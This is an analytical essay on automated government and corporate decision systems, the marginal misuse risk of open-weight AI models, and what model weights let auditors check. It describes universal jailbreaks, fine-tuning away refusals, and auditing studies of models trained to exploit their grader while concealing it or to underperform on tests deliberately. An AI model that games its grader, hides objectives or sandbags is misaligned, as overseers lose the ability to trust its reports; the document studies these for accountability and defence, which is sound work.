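Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined records from several government agencies to flag people for investigation over possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil society groups sued.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. A major reason was that the system was not transparent enough for anybody to check. The groups that sued did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person, which would have been very difficult because people did not know whether it had flagged them.

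Disclosure would have answered much of the court's objection, although showing the model to the judges and an independent expert might have been enough. The government's argument about evasion has some force for indicators that a fraudster can easily change, such as the timing of a claim, but almost none for characteristics like nationality.

Data-driven fraud profiling has continued since SyRI ended. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

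### Lawsuits over nH Predict and Workday

Far less has been proven about companies' systems, because no public inquiry has examined them as the Royal Commission examined Robodebt. People have to sue instead, as they did in two American cases.

The first case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. The patients had belonged to its Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance for older Americans. The families allege that the company used the predictions to end payment for care that doctors considered necessary, and disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says that nH Predict is a guide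 for planning care and that the company's decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

The lawsuit's best-known claim is an error rate of 90%, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the figures do not show that 90% of all denials were wrong. The other 9,980 could be mostly wrong or mostly right, and the allegation is a good reason to examine them.

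In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the dispute is largely about who made them. Publishing nH Predict would let researchers check whether it underestimates the needs of some patients, such as those who live alone, but it would not show whether employees felt free to disagree with it. Internal instructions and the records of individual cases are better evidence of that.

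The second lawsuit concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used the software. He alleges that it discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 a federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, so a supplier cannot necessarily escape discrimination law by saying its customers are responsible. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither this ruling nor the one in the UnitedHealth case decided whether the software had harmed anybody.

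Examining Workday's model alone would only partly show whether the software treats older applicants fairly. Each employer chooses its own settings and requirements, so the outcome could be fair at one company and unfair at another. The most direct test would compare results for similar applicants of different ages, using records that Workday and the employers hold. A court can order them to hand over those records whether or not the model is public.

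### Why people could not put mistakes right

Robodebt and the Dutch authorities both made people prove their innocence. The burden of proof matters more in an automated system because it decides what happens to everyone who does not respond. When someone did not reply under the older Australian procedure, the department had more work to do. Robodebt instead assigned that person a debt, and the trials had already shown that most people would not reply. The scheme could therefore collect most easily from people who were ill, had moved or could not use the website, whether or not they owed anything.

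The family or applicant may also find nobody with the power to correct a mistake. The Dutch tax authorities had officials review each case, but an official who cannot see why a family got a high score has little reason to doubt it. Robodebt's compliance officers had instructions to send people back to the website. A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they can see the evidence and are free to overrule the software. It also helps if their employer doesn't judge them by how much money they recover or how closely they follow a prediction.

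In the public cases, governments themselves withheld the information. A private supplier can also claim that its software is a trade secret, and the person affected usually has no contract with it. If the system were built on an open-weight model, the supplier could not claim that the model itself was secret, but the agency could still keep its thresholds and the person's file secret.

A successful appeal may help only the person who makes it. Robodebt continued after the department lost cases at the tribunal because correcting a few debts cost it very little compared with ending the scheme. Class actions, published rulings and a regulator that can inspect a whole system are more likely to change how the system treats people who never complain.

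### Legal rights to contest a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

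The word "solely" could exclude a system like the Dutch one, in which an official looked at each case. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

In February 2025 the same court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Under EU law, publishing a model would therefore not be enough to explain a decision, and a company can give a proper explanation without publishing its model.

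The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, screen job applicants or set health insurance prices. Developers must document such systems and design them so that people can oversee and override them. Someone seriously and adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the part that AI played. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring.

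These rules might not cover another Robodebt. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. The GDPR applies whether or not a system counts as AI, so it would offer better protection.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so protection depends on the state and the type of decision. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not an algorithm, to decide whether to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. This law probably would not help patients in the nH Predict case, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that lead to discrimination and required them to tell people when they use it in decisions such as hiring. Colorado passed a broader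 law in 2024, covering areas such as jobs, housing and insurance, but postponed it before it took effect.

In 2023, the Australian government agreed to consider a legal framework for automated decisions (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). Three years later, a member of parliament was still trying to create one through a private member's bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (Wright, 2026, *No more Robodebt*). Australians could already ask for a review under Robodebt, but the scheme would have ended sooner if the agency, after losing a case, had been required to recheck everyone it had treated the same way.

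## Misuse of released models

People use open-weight models to hack into computer systems and to make sexual images of others without their consent. Many of them could use a closed model or older software instead, so the marginal risk of publishing a model is smaller than the total harm people do with it.

### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for working out what open models add to a particular danger:

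1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against sharing the material.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the harm, compared with older tools, web search or closed models.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the increase, including by using AI themselves.
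6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Suppose 100 people want to carry out some attack, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding alone and a 3% chance with a capable model. Without AI, one attack succeeds on average. If only closed models exist and 20 of the 100 people get past the safeguards, the average is 1.4. If anyone can download a model, the average is 3. Publication therefore causes 1.6 of the three successful attacks, since 1.4 would be expected with closed models alone. If 80 people could get past a closed model's safeguards, publication would cause 0.4.

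Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six could show by itself that open models had made the danger worse, though they may still be right. Kapoor and colleagues also made preliminary estimates of the marginal risk. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use models too, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Most of the 25 authors were academics or worked for nonprofits, but some worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which benefit from open models.

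They acknowledged that the framework does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Their approach soon caught on. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded broad agreement that people should judge openness by marginal risk. People agree less on how much marginal risk is acceptable. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

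In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to find software flaws automatically. Two years later, in an independent test reported by Lawfare, the open model Kimi K2.5 was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. The low estimate of this risk also depended on two assumptions that are now in doubt: that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, and that stronger models would not upset the balance between them.

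### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that take a goal from an operator, divide it into steps, run hacking tools and use the results to choose the next step. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because these frameworks were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission.

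The NCSC's statement groups open models with resold access to closed ones, so it does not show how much of the rise would have happened without open weights. If open models did not exist, some attackers would have paid a reseller. The record also covers only a short period. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

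On 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the American agencies targeted or announce any arrests. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but it gave no count and did not distinguish attempts from break-ins.

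The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes individual campaigns, including one in which a group based in China targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them. People still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks in the campaigns documented so far.

Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, an open-source framework intended for testing a network's security. Because such a framework can work with open or closed models, the warning is better evidence about AI in hacking than about open weights. But ARTEX does show how little it achieves to withdraw software after release. It was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. By 24 November, 8,427 ARTEX control panels had been seen on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to legitimate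 researchers.

### How capable open models are at hacking

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, lagged the frontier in cyber skills by six to seven months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* based this estimate on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish.

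Despite the shorter lag, open models were still well behind the best closed models. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, but two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were much better at hacking than any earlier model. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

As of July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at cyberattacks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test. The most demanding exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished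 it in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did for about 20 of the flaws.

One success in ten is still worrying, because an attacker can try many times. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone first gave it access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

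Open models also make repeated attempts cheaper. AISI put the price of one long run at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

In another study in October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A skilled reader can locate a flaw from its fix in public code, and users stay exposed until the update reaches them. Writing such an attack used to require rare expertise, so the short wait between publishing a fix and delivering it was less dangerous. The study shows that a downloadable model can now do this work, but a closed model with its safeguards disabled might do it better.

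### What openness adds to hacking

Attackers also get a lot of help from closed models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that Anthropic found signs of low-skilled attackers using its models to work at the level of far more capable attackers. Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, so its data cannot show whether open models help attackers more or less.

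Closed models do resist misuse more. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused to develop an attack on a known flaw when CAISI stated no malicious purpose.

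Safeguards can fail on closed models too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers of those models can still respond to the jailbreaks.

Open models therefore seem to help attackers more by being cheap, private and impossible to cut off than by enabling new kinds of attack. The NCSC said that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new, and that the tools their agents ran gave them "no new capability". The marginal risk is probably higher than it was in 2024, because open models can now carry out long attacks. How much higher depends mainly on how easily the same attackers could get a closed model to help them.

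### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can download the same models, as Hugging Face did after the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. In his example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

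The best evidence for the defenders is how quickly flaws are being fixed. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Some of the tools are open. Cisco, which makes network equipment, has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code.

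But Epoch's Firefox study suggests that a published fix can help attackers until users install it, so faster fixes are most useful to organisations that can install them quickly. Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers with AI agents. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target, but a hospital that lets an agent change its network could interrupt patients' care. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* similarly warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers.

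David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. But the NCSC says that ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. It also says that the new attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though this may change if attackers build quieter ones.

In the months before an open model catches up with a closed one, defenders can use the closed model to look for flaws that attackers will later find with the open one. This mainly benefits organisations with access to the closed model and staff to act on its findings.

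### Biology

The most thorough public test of an open model for biological misuse is OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Most developers instead test the version they are about to publish, which will refuse many dangerous requests. The researchers assumed an attacker with good technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of compute, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

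The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further on biology and web searching, and tested its knowledge, its ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and related skills.

OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had judged its closed model o3 to be below that threshold, and the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was a point ahead. The altered model was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than an updated version of DeepSeek's R1.

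OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk. On most of its tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. The company's internal safety advisers agreed that even the altered model had not reached the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The method is good because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, and gpt-oss may have added even less than they thought. But a written test cannot show how much help someone would get in a real laboratory.

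The result also applies only to 2025. That summer, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology. Open models have since surpassed that summer's closed models in general ability, so the study offers little reassurance about today's best open models.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI made its decision by its own rules and without outside oversight. Still, OpenAI did more than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. When they wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it in this way before release.

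Tests of later models leave large gaps. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models, and in more detail, but CAISI measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer could hold an attacker back. SaferAI's results are more worrying. They placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and the model refused none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses.

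The strongest closed models probably contain more knowledge of biology than any open one, and some people will get past their safeguards. With an open model, though, a patient attacker can remove the refusals once and then ask anything in private. This matters a great deal if attackers mainly lack knowledge, and much less if they mainly lack materials and laboratory skill. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which a language model gave people little more access to dangerous information than the internet did, but the models in those studies were far weaker than today's.

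### Sexual imagery

Open image generators have done the clearest harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. They base this partly on work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. In October 2023 the foundation reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. These figures cover one forum early in the technology's history, so they do not show how much of this material exists now.

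Adults are victims of sexualised fake images too. People were altering photographs to make such images long before open models, first with Photoshop and later with simple AI tools. One bot on the messaging app Telegram produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models such as Stable Diffusion let people train a version on pictures of a particular person. Once somebody shares that version, people without technical skill can use it, often on an ordinary laptop or phone.

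A closed generator can cause the same harm when its owner allows it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. This estimate uses a much broader definition than the Internet Watch Foundation's count, so the two are not comparable. After a public outcry, xAI restricted the feature, which it could do only because the images came from its own servers.

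The marginal risk is therefore high, even though closed models can also cause enormous harm when their owners fail to act. Defenders also gain very little from equal access, because having the same image generator does not make a victim safer.

Withholding future models would not stop this misuse, because the existing ones are already good enough for it. These models are also small, so a testing law aimed at frontier models would probably not cover them. Kapoor and colleagues considered it more practical to target the sites that share model versions made for abuse, and the images themselves. Stop NCII, a nonprofit service, already coordinates the removal of known images across large platforms, but it cannot reach encrypted chats or the dark web.

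### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests, but this works poorly for models with open weights. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of model versions on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Filters that check questions and answers are even easier to remove because they are separate programs.

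Attempts to make a finished model unlearn dangerous knowledge have also been easy to undo. Casper and colleagues report that many such defences fail within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The best have lasted several hundred steps in outside tests. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on safeguards, describes this as more robust than changing the model afterwards. Some filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

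Filtering training data has worked best when developers removed a whole field of knowledge, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as abusive language. It may not suit hacking, since defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even in biology, partial filtering may have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

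A model that lacks some knowledge can also get it from documents. In one experiment, a model trained on data filtered to remove information on biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that withstands that many steps is a real obstacle only if the attacker also struggles to find suitable training data.

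Modular training aims to keep a type of knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the public version. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its recent research on this with the company AE Studio was promising. If it works, a developer could train one model, give the full version to vetted biologists, and publish the version without that part. The main test is whether outsiders can cheaply restore what the developer left out.

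None of these methods can yet justify releasing a model that would otherwise be dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate what a model might do after realistic tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that current evaluations do not provide enough confidence for release decisions.

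### What would settle the size of the marginal risk

The most useful evidence on cyberattacks would be a count of incidents by the AI model the attackers used. Investigators cannot always identify the model, but they sometimes recover an attacker's files, and researchers are developing methods to tell which original model a modified copy came from. If the NCSC and CISA published how many attackers whose model was identified used open weights, how many used stolen or resold access to closed models, and how many in each group broke in, outsiders could start to estimate how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks.

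A crackdown on resellers would help show whether attackers can replace closed models with open ones. If attacks fell and stayed down, open models would be a poor substitute, and their marginal risk would be smaller than many people fear. If attackers switched to open models within weeks and succeeded just as often, controls on closed models would be achieving little because open ones were available. Investigators would need to follow the same groups over time, since attacks also rise and fall for other reasons.

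For biology, researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task that requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. Some would have only the internet, some would have a closed model with its usual safeguards, and others would use an open model without refusals under supervision. The difference in results between the last two groups would best measure what openness adds. Developers should also retrain competing open models as thoroughly as their own before claiming that a release changes little.

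Child-protection bodies could report how many new sexual images came from open generators, how many from closed ones and how many from tools they could not identify. A large unidentified share would be a reason for caution, because abusers have a strong incentive to remove any marks a generator leaves.

Counting incidents works much less well for rare catastrophes. If open models created a 5% chance of a disastrous biological attack every year, there would be an 81% chance of four years without one. A few years without incidents should therefore reassure people much more about common crimes than about engineered pandemics. To assess the risk of pandemics, they will have to rely on laboratory trials and tests of altered models.

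## What access to a model's weights lets outsiders check

Outsiders have used released weights to find faults and political censorship that developers had not disclosed. This supports the argument, often made by supporters of open models, that publishing weights helps the public hold powerful organisations to account. But outsiders can use weights to study how a model behaves, not to learn what an agency or company did with it, which is the subject of most complaints about surveillance and automated decisions.

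### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and study the outputs, like an ordinary API customer. "White-box" access covers the whole model, including its weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and details of how people use it. The table below is based mainly on the paper.

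| Access | What an outsider can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Run standard tests, look for inputs that cause failures, compare answers about similar people | The cause of a failure, and whether the model or a separate filter produced an answer |
| Weights | Use the model's internal calculations to find failures, retrain it to expose hidden abilities, keep a copy that nobody can change | The training data, the developer's reasons, and how any organisation uses the model |
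| Training data and records | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision, and check what the developer or deployer knew | How the model responds to new inputs, unless the auditor can also run it |

A model accepts so many possible inputs that tests through an API can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

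Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. With API access, an auditor can ask the same questions while posing as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. With the weights, the auditor can check whether the model's internal calculations represent the user's politics. If they don't, the model is unlikely to pander even on questions the auditor never thought to ask. The tools for this are imperfect and may miss a representation that is there. Some of these researchers work for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from rules that give auditors more access.

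*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, but notes that such access carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how a system would behave in practice. Seeing that behavior matters for accountability because people deal with a whole system, which may include filters, extra instructions and a database. Someone who downloads only the model may miss faults in those other parts.

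### The hidden-objective experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

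This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from only four teams. The successful teams had the weights and the data, so the result cannot show which made the difference. An ordinary open-weight release would have given them only the weights.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor was an AI agent, which could repeat the exercise many times, unlike human teams, who know the answer after one attempt. The agent could chat with each model, usually had one extra tool, and finished by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

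With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied pieces of plain text, which the model under test continued without the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than about two percentage points.

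*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to hide a fact, such as the user's gender. One of the best methods for uncovering the fact was "prefilling", in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish.

Both studies count as "black-box" some methods that many API customers cannot use, so their results weaken the case for weights less than they seem to. A provider may not let customers write the start of a reply or remove the chat format, but anyone with the weights can do both. In these experiments, controlling how the model ran was more useful than looking inside it. A closed developer could give auditors the same control without publishing the weights.

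Both studies also used models with implanted secrets, which may be easier to find than accidental faults. Other secrets are harder to expose from outside. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Censorship in Chinese models

When a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, the cause could be a filter on the company's website. Outsiders who have the weights can check whether the model itself is also censored. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 was. The researchers collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored but that three models from other companies did not treat as harmful. In 97% of these cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing outright, so an auditor who counted only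 refusals would have missed nearly all of them.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version of R1 that it said was free of this censorship, and its own tests supported the claim. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, reached the same conclusion about the full version of a 70-billion-parameter model in this family. But when they tested a compressed copy, which people use to save memory, it again refused requests in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Perplexity may not have known this. Their method also worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, because Anthropic's API allowed prefilling.

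The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive details in the instructions made the downloaded R1 write less secure code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote code with severe flaws in 19% of cases, and in 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of such details, so some would have looked worse by chance, but it reports that several of the differences were statistically significant. It thinks the effect was probably unintended and may be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values. Outsiders cannot confirm this explanation from the weights because DeepSeek has not published the training data.

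Researchers can detect political censorship in Chinese models without access to the weights. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares how Chinese and other models answered 145 political questions, a test that anyone with API access could repeat. The weights helped researchers locate the censorship and study ways to remove it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models occasionally gave correct answers about subjects on which they usually gave false ones, so the models must have learned the facts. Retraining the models to be honest about unrelated subjects made them more truthful about the censored ones, though no method removed every false answer.

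Open weights let outsiders partly repair a model without the developer's consent. This helps people who use the repaired version, but it does not make DeepSeek or Alibaba accountable to anyone.

Training data can show where a bias comes from. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes a study in Nature that used different kinds of access for different steps:

1. In a large public training dataset, researchers found more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents whose wording overlapped substantially with state-coordinated media. Only about 12% came from known government or news sites.
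2. They trained a small open model further on scripted news of this kind. Its answers became more favourable nearly 80% of the time, compared with the unmodified model.
3. They asked commercial models political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time.

The first step required public data, and the second required a model the researchers could retrain. The third required only ordinary access. But the companies keep their training data secret, so the explanation for the commercial models is still an inference, though well supported.

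### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies on 100 questions about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 57.9 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

The 2024 average rose partly because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which often contained new information. The 2025 edition changed many of the questions and some of the companies it covered, so the fall in the average may exaggerate the decline in transparency. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

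According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the median developer of an open model scored 5.5 points higher than the median developer of a closed one. The open developers scored higher mainly because they disclosed more about how they built their models. Closed developers tended to say more about risks and how they enforced their rules for users.

In 2024, companies scored worst on the subjects that matter most to people affected by AI. They earned 15% of the available points for disclosing a model's impact after release and 7% for access to training data. None earned a point for showing which industries or how many people its model affected.

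The newest edition of the index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), again found open developers more transparent on average. The five open developers averaged about 50 and the other eight about 35. But two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, account for the whole difference. The three more influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. A company that publishes weights may therefore be no more open about anything else than one that doesn't.

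Mozilla found that none of sixteen open releases gave the training-data information that open-source AI requires. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the Initiative approves. Such a licence gives people permission to study a model but not the material they would need. The European Open Source AI Index criticised the French developer Mistral for releasing weights without data after signing a letter championing open data.

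Developers have a strong legal reason to keep their training data secret. Publishing it may show copyright owners exactly what a company copied, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit. Companies that disclose more therefore risk more lawsuits, and disclosure is unlikely to improve much unless the law requires it of every company or protects those that do it voluntarily.

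### Which parts of accountability weights serve

Access to weights helps most with the information part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because outsiders can get that information without anyone's cooperation. But a deployer's conduct also depends on choices the weights do not contain.

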